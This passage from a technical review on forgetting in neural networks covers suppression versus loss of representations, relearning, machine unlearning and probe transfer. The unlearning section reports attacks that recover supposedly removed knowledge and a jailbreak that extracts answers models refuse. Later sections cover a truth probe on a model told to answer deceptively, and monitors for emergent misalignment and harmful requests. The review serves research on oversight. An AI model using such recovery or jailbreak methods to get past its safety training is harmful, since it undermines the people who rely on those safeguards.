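The simplified formula predicts that level 4 takes 5.2 times as long as level 1. However, half the rules survive in this experiment, so $k$ is not much smaller than $m$, and the full formula gives a ratio of only 3.8. The agreement with the simplified formula may therefore be partly a coincidence.

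Luo, Lee and colleagues point out a bigger gap in the argument, which holds only for level 1. At higher levels, the right answer depends on combinations of features that a linear readout can't compute, and the loss has already changed by the time those levels start to adapt. They also fine-tuned a linearized copy of the transformer with fixed features. The copy suppressed level 1 at the same time as the real model but took longer at the higher levels. So the real model's features must adapt during suppression, even though kept and deleted synonyms still look alike. Why the simple scaling works at every level is an open problem.

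### Noise that nothing corrects

If a weight change harms the kept rules, the loss rises and later steps correct it. Damage to the deleted rules isn't corrected this way, because those rules never appear in the data. Luo, Lee and colleagues hypothesize that this damage accumulates as random differences between batches change the weights, while the average gradient neither damages nor protects the model's representation of the deleted rules.

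Their test uses a property of Adam, the optimizer they trained with. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size,

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each step therefore has a size of roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however small the gradient is. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, it typically moves $\eta\sqrt t$.

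For example, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight needs 100 steps to move 0.01 in a constant direction but about 10,000 steps to move that far at random. Tripling the learning rate cuts these figures to about 33 and 1,100, so steady movement should be three times as fast and random drift nine times as fast.

The researchers used learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Multiplying time by the learning rate made the curves for the use of deleted rules coincide, but the curves for $q$ and the linear probe coincided only when time was multiplied by the square of the learning rate. Late in fine-tuning, multiplying time by the square also made the curves for distance from the pretrained weights coincide, and this distance grew roughly as $\sqrt t$.

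Another possible cause is that the training loss keeps pushing down the probability of deleted rules long after the model has stopped using them. To test this, the researchers dropped any wrong token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest score, making its probability less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's. With this bounded loss, the share of deleted rules leveled off at a small value, but $q$ and the probe's accuracy declined just as before. Continued suppression therefore didn't cause the representation to disappear.

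Neither test shows that the movement is purely random. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, show that noise can produce a slow, steady movement among equally good solutions, often toward flatter regions of the loss. Its speed is proportional to $\eta^2$, so tripling the learning rate would also speed it up ninefold. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, derive similar behavior for Adam. The weight distance grows as $\sqrt t$, which favors a random walk, but a smaller steady movement could still cause much of the damage. Fine-tuning many copies of one checkpoint on different random batches would help separate the two, since averaging the copies would largely cancel out the random movements.

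Tripling the learning rate also doesn't always make noise-driven drift nine times faster. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a linear network that had already learned its task. Its hidden representation kept rotating while its performance stayed the same, and representations of inputs it saw more often drifted more slowly. In Pashakhanloo (2025), *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, part of the noise comes from inputs that the network has learned to ignore. The drift rate in several of these networks is proportional to $\eta^3$, so tripling the learning rate would make drift 27 times faster. At an exact solution, the noise has no component along the set of equally good solutions, so it has to push the network off that set before it can move the network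 along it. These networks were trained without Adam, so they don't contradict the ninefold result, but they show that it depends on the network and the training method.

### Holding the weights in place

If movement of the weights erodes the representation, limiting that movement should preserve it. Luo, Lee and colleagues added a pull toward the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, which moves each weight slightly back at every step:

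$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta).$$

Pulling the weights toward their earlier values resembles EWC with every weight given the same importance. A strong enough pull kept the probe's accuracy on deleted rules close to 100% for the whole run, while a weak one only delayed the decline. The model stopped using deleted rules just as quickly in either case, because that requires only a small change in the weights. Such a pull would therefore be counterproductive in machine unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge rather than hide it.

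Weight decay has the opposite effect because it pulls every weight toward zero, and so away from its pretrained value. It acts over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1. When this was shorter than the time noise needed, weight decay determined how quickly the representation decayed. When it was longer, weight decay made little difference.

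The theory predicts how the survival time changes with the learning rate, but not the survival time itself. Representations lasted longer in models trained on languages with 8 or 10 rules per symbol than in models trained on languages with 6. But the 8- and 10-rule models had also trained ten times as long and had larger weights, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### How quickly the rules come back

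Luo, Lee and colleagues also retrained fine-tuned models on the original language and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the choices at each level. Models that had stopped using the rules but still represented them relearned levels 2 to 4 much faster than an untrained network learned them. After the representations had decayed, only the root level was still faster to relearn, and levels 1 to 3 took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

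Relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, so the model needed more steps to undo the suppression. Relearning speed therefore depends on both how much of the representation survives and how deeply training has suppressed the behavior. These results come from a single run.

The findings apply to fine-tuning that narrows the range of training data. When the researchers instead replaced all the rules at one level with new ones, the model lost its ability to predict through that level and the levels above it. It then relearned them in order, and recovery took longer when the replaced level was lower. The probes in this experiment used the new language, so the results can't show whether the old representations survived.

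### French, Turkish and Python

To see whether real language behaves the same way, Luo, Lee and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone for 100,000 steps. French nearly disappeared from its output in fewer than 100 steps.

To test whether the model still understood French, researchers compared its representation of each French sentence with its representation of the same words in shuffled order. A model that had lost the language would represent the two similarly. The representations became much more similar only after about 100 steps of fine-tuning. Until then, a relevant French context also helped the model predict an English sentence as much as an English context did. By the end of fine-tuning, French context helped the model barely more than it helped one that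 had never trained on French.

Relearning followed the same pattern. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately when it trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed almost as much training as a model that had seen only English. Fine-tuning on French instead, or pairing English with Turkish, gave similar results.

The French result supports the separation between suppression and loss, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the loss. The representation began to decay much sooner after suppression than in the artificial language, and the researchers varied the learning rate only there. Unlike the artificial-language fine-tuning data, the English documents contained new material, so the average gradient could have helped overwrite French along with the noise. Weight decay probably wasn't responsible, because it would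 take about 170,000 steps to act at the settings they used, and runs without it showed the same trend.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the code-writing model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on about 835,000 Python files, after converting each file to a single style of indentation or of text formatting. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases".

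### Capacity and the optimizer

A lack of spare capacity can't explain the forgetting in the artificial language, because the fine-tuning data contained no new rules to store. Spare capacity matters when a model has something new to learn, as Marek, Cho and colleagues showed in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalizing changes to their predictions on text the models had generated. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

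With a weak penalty, all the models tested could reach the target for Spanish, but they forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, models that were too small or had trained too long never reached the target. The researchers inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring what each model had stored.

A lower fine-tuning learning rate also caused less forgetting, with diminishing returns, in models that started from the same English loss and reached the same Spanish loss. The number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. We would expect this pattern if noise contributes to the forgetting. Over about $1/\eta$ steps, a weight moves at random by roughly $\eta\sqrt{1/\eta} = \sqrt\eta$. A learning rate 100 times lower would reduce this random movement tenfold but leave the steady movement the same, so forgetting would level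 off. Marek, Cho and colleagues didn't test whether the models had lost English or merely suppressed it.

Replay made it possible to use a high learning rate without much forgetting. It also worked on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model whose original training data are not public. Given only the marker that starts a document, Llama wrote text resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing changes to its predictions on this text almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge while it learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The penalty also worked when applied to Llama's predictions on another model's public pretraining data. Ordinary training on those data, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because Llama had to learn an unfamiliar collection of text.

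Adam may cause some of the forgetting. Each training step slightly lowers the scores of all the tokens that aren't the right answer. For tokens that rarely appear in the new data, these downward pushes are tiny but consistent, and Adam scales them up to nearly full-sized steps. With a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ and the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, each step is 99% of the learning rate. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ would cut it to 1%. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that raising $\epsilon$ only for the readout weights of such tokens removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven settings, without using old data or reducing new learning. This is compatible with the bounded-loss test, in which the representation decayed even after similar pushes had stopped, because the readout and the representation can deteriorate for different reasons.

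## How can one tell what a model has retained?

People also fail to produce things they still remember. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had 929 high-school students listen once to lists of up to 48 words, with the category named before each word or group of words ("weapons" came before "bomb" and "cannon"). Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered on numbered lines, and the other half did so on a sheet that listed the categories. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students who saw the categories recalled 19.8 more words on average, or 126% more. Both groups had heard the same recording, so many of the words missed by the students without the categories must still have been in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible.

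Tulving and Pearlstone also considered whether the students were guessing, since someone who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it. On one 24-word list, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others and got 1.7 more right. The researchers estimated from word-association data that lucky guesses would explain only 0.16 of those 1.7 words. For a neural network, a refitted readout plays the role of the category names. It can also overstate what the network has retained, by solving the old task with features that the network would have had without learning that task.

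### Five tests and their controls

The first test in the table reveals the least about a model's internals, and the last can identify why the model fails.

| Test | What success shows | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the old questions in several wordings | The model can still use the knowledge | Failure may only mean that no prompt reached it | Questions on material the model never saw |
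| Refit the readout | The layer has enough information for the task | The new readout may learn the task itself | The same refit on a network that skipped the task |
| Map the activations linearly back to an earlier checkpoint | Training re-encoded the old information | The map may recover only general features | The same map from a network that skipped the task |
| Time the relearning | Past training left something useful in the weights | General skill speeds up any similar task | Relearning speed of a network that skipped the task |
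| Undo the suspected cause | That cause contributed to the failure | The intervention may supply the missing knowledge | The same intervention on a network that skipped the task, and a random change of equal size |

Training a second large language model without one part of the first one's training data usually costs too much. Invented facts, such as those in Zheng and colleagues' relearning test, are a cheaper control because a model can't learn them anywhere else.

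### What a probe proves

Hewitt and Liang proposed a different control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They argued that only the probe itself can learn such a task. They therefore subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones and called the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 71% on random labels has a selectivity of 26 points. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy.

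But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe's accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when it read a model with random weights. That accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, probably because a good representation makes words easy to tell apart and their labels easy to memorize. A rich representation could therefore have low selectivity. For questions about forgetting, a safer control is a network that was never trained on the task.

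A simple probe can also miss information that the model has retained. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Making the probe more powerful reduces this risk but makes the probe more likely to learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has retained.

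Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten objects. They fitted probes at each layer and copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained objects, yet copying those patches' activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying a single object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. They studied one network on simple synthetic images, so the layers may differ in other networks or tasks.

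A language model showed a weaker version of the same mismatch. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truth-detecting probe to Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

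The contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, so the probe's other features had some influence on the answers. The flips also went mostly in one direction. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. An intervention can therefore change a model's answers without restoring its knowledge.

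### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A network learns to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in photographs, with equal numbers of each, and gets 98% right. In its last layer, each class lies two standard deviations of noise from the boundary between them, which gives that accuracy. The network then trains on unrelated tasks under three different settings. Each time, its representation of mushrooms moves away from the old readout, and the readout's accuracy falls to 52%. Another network trains on the same unrelated tasks but never sees a mushroom.

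| Test | Misread | Faded | Erased | Never saw mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own readout | 52% | 52% | 52% | none |
| Refitted readout | 98% | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| Linear map back, then the old readout | 97% | 83% | 67% | 67% |
| Training steps to regain 95% | 30 | 400 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Refitted readout, after returning the mushroom neurons to their old strength | 98% | 98% | 69% | none |

The network's own answers don't distinguish the three cases. Refitting the readout fully repairs the misread network. After the same refitting, the erased network scores 69%, well above chance, but a network that never saw a mushroom scores the same and takes equally long to learn the task. The 69% therefore reflects general skill with photographs. Training on mushrooms had added 29 points, of which the misread network keeps all, the faded network 15 and the erased network none.

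A score of 84% has two possible explanations. The signal may have halved while the noise stayed the same, so that each class now lies one standard deviation from the boundary. Or the network may have lost one clue, such as the shape of the gills, and kept the rest. Relearning would be quicker than learning from scratch in both cases, so the fourth row can't distinguish them, but the last row can. Doubling the output of only the neurons that responded to mushrooms in the earlier checkpoint brings the signal back to two standard deviations and accuracy to 98%. If the network had lost a clue, strengthening the others would not bring it back.

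### What machine unlearning leaves behind

Researchers have run many of these tests on models that were supposed to forget. Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, such as private data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that, when unlearning had preserved the model's other abilities, an attack designed to recover hidden information restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining for every method tested.

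Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied 100 removal requests in a row to a 6-billion-parameter language model. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the unwanted data. They then briefly retrained the model on those data. They also measured how far its activations had moved from the original model's, using the two directions in which the original activations varied most, and averaged the result over layers.

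| Learning rate for unlearning | Accuracy on unwanted data, before | After unlearning | After relearning | Average movement after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9% | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133 |

After unlearning, the model performed very badly at all three rates, but it failed to recover only at the highest rate, where its activations had moved more than ten times as far as at the other two. The distance activations move could therefore predict whether a model will recover, though this evidence comes from only three settings.

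Retraining on the unwanted data could simply have taught the model that data again, so its accuracy on the data it was meant to keep is more informative. At the middle rate, this accuracy fell from 65.5% to 6.2% and returned to 65.0%, although the relearning set didn't include the data to be kept. Much of what gradient ascent destroyed was evidently a general ability to produce sensible predictions, which a little training on related text repaired.

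Failure to recover is harder to interpret. With a more selective method, Xu and colleagues reduced accuracy on the unwanted data from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but a stronger reminder might have worked, since in their main experiments relearning on a tenth of the unwanted data had restored performance. Tulving and Pearlstone similarly cautioned that their students might have remembered still more words with better cues.

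Image classifiers show how an intervention can supply the knowledge it is meant to detect. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on a pretrained vision transformer that had to forget one class, such as birds. They used an SAE to find features specific to the class and pushed those features in the unlearned model toward their values in the original model. For feature $j$, the new value was

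$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big),$$

which goes ten times as far as copying the original value. Most methods appeared to have only suppressed the class. One model recognized birds 6% of the time after unlearning and 100% of the time after the change.

However, a model retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without any bird images from the new dataset also went from 0% to between 96% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues infer that it had kept bird features from pretraining. They may be right, but the test writes the original model's bird signal into the layer, so success shows mainly that the later layers can still respond to that signal. The only method that stayed at 0% throughout resets layers, which could have removed either the bird features or the ability to respond to them. Running the intervention on a network never trained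 on birds, even in pretraining, would help distinguish retained features from the ability to respond to the inserted signal.

Other researchers have compared whole representations. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that every unlearned image model it tested had a higher CKA with the original model than with one retrained without the unwanted data, and that the unlearning methods mainly changed the last layer. In *Erase at the Core* (2026), one method reduced accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes to 0.37%, but the model's CKA with the original was still 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a retrained model. Given CKA's flaws, these scores are only suggestive. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that successful unlearning need not reproduce the retrained model's representations, so a mismatch with that model doesn't prove that the unlearned model retained information from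 the data.

Safety training can also leave information in place. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) probed models for answers that they normally refuse to give, such as estimates of a country's average IQ. The probes' predictions correlated at over 0.8 with the answers the models gave after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal. Those answers are guesses, not facts, and a probe might predict them from something related, such as a country's wealth. Still, some probes fitted before safety and instruction training kept working afterward, which suggests that the training suppressed the answers without relocating the information behind them.

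### Catching it during training

It would be more useful to tell suppression from loss while training is still running. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposed a detector that checks old tasks every 100 steps. It combines an alignment score $A$, for how well the model's output scores match the right answer, with the CKA $K$ between the current and earlier representations, the size of the gradient $G$ and the drop in performance $\Delta P$:

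$$R = 0.4A + 0.4K + 0.2G, \qquad S = 0.4(1-A) + 0.4R + 0.2\,\Delta P .$$

$R$ is meant to predict whether the loss is reversible. When $S$ and $R$ are both above 0.6 and $A$ is below 0.7, the detector reports spurious forgetting and retrains only the output layer on 50 to 100 old examples. If $R$ is low, it replays old data instead.

Wang tested the system on four Qwen language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two text-classification datasets. It correctly identified the type of forgetting in 86.2% to 90.6% of cases, and its quick repair worked 94% to 96% of the time. The system added about 12% overhead to training.

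The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because the detector may only have learned to distinguish light training from heavy training. Wang labeled forgetting by how it was produced, as "spurious" when the bottom 30% of layers were frozen and "true" when training ran for ten epochs instead of three. Testing on held-out old facts after a little retraining, as Zheng and colleagues did, would have shown independently which kind of forgetting had occurred.

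The formulas also don't fit Wang's own example of a detected case, in which $A$ is 0.48, $G$ is 0.12 and accuracy has fallen to 68.3%. Even if $K$ were a perfect 1 and accuracy had been 100% beforehand, $R$ would be 0.62 and $S$ only 0.52, too low to trigger the detector. The detector also needs old examples at every check, so it can't be used when they are gone.

Other monitors look for specific changes and don't require testing the model on the old task. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measures how far it has moved along directions that represent traits in the original model. The aim is to predict when narrow fine-tuning will make a model misbehave more broadly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed SAE to every checkpoint and records how each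 feature's average activation changes. Both methods assume that a direction found in one checkpoint has the same meaning in the next.

### Do the tools survive an update?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted linear probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a "distilled" model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. The table shows how far the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated, and the change in AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.

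| Base model | AUC on the base model | Rotation, distilled | AUC change, distilled | Rotation, chat | AUC change, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The rotation hardly affected the probes. In a simple model with two round clouds of points, a probe whose target has turned by 30 degrees keeps $\cos 30° \approx 87\%$ of the separation between the classes. The probes kept 88% to 98% of it on the distilled models, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions they don't use. AUC is also insensitive near 0.9, where losing a tenth of the separation lowers it by about 0.02. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the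 angle alone is weak evidence of damage to any one ability.

The threshold for flagging a request did not transfer as well. On a separate set of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% with the base models and 38% to 68% with the distilled ones. Anyone reusing a probe would need to reset its threshold for the new model.

A probe may also transfer because it detects wording, which any successor model has to represent. On the prompts used for training, which include harmless questions with alarming words, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On the separate set, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. A text-only classifier is therefore a useful extra control for tracking forgetting. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's transfer shows little about what the model has retained.

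SAEs transfer less consistently. Tsatsos cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The same approach reconstructed a small Gemma model's activations poorly. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, compared several model families and, according to Tsatsos, found that base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. The old features still mattered in the chat models but became active in different patterns. Galichin and colleagues recommend tracking how existing features change instead of looking only for new ones.

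Good reconstruction is thus only weak evidence that an SAE's features have kept their meaning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on four tasks and tracked changes in the raw activations and in the features of the base model's SAE. It treats any change in the features as a real shift in the representation, because the SAE stays fixed. But an SAE sets weak features to zero, so even a small shift in the activations can switch a feature on or off. A feature that stops activating may have moved just below its threshold, and a linear probe for the same pattern would help to check.

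Evidence is thinnest on whether steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, still work after more training. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a fitted linear map to move them between models of different sizes, not between checkpoints of one model. Probes transferred well from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The paper also moved directions that make a model answer in another language from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. These worked almost as well as the larger model's own directions for some languages and almost not at all for others. A probe only requires a detectable pattern in the new model, whereas a steering direction works only if the later layers respond to it as before.
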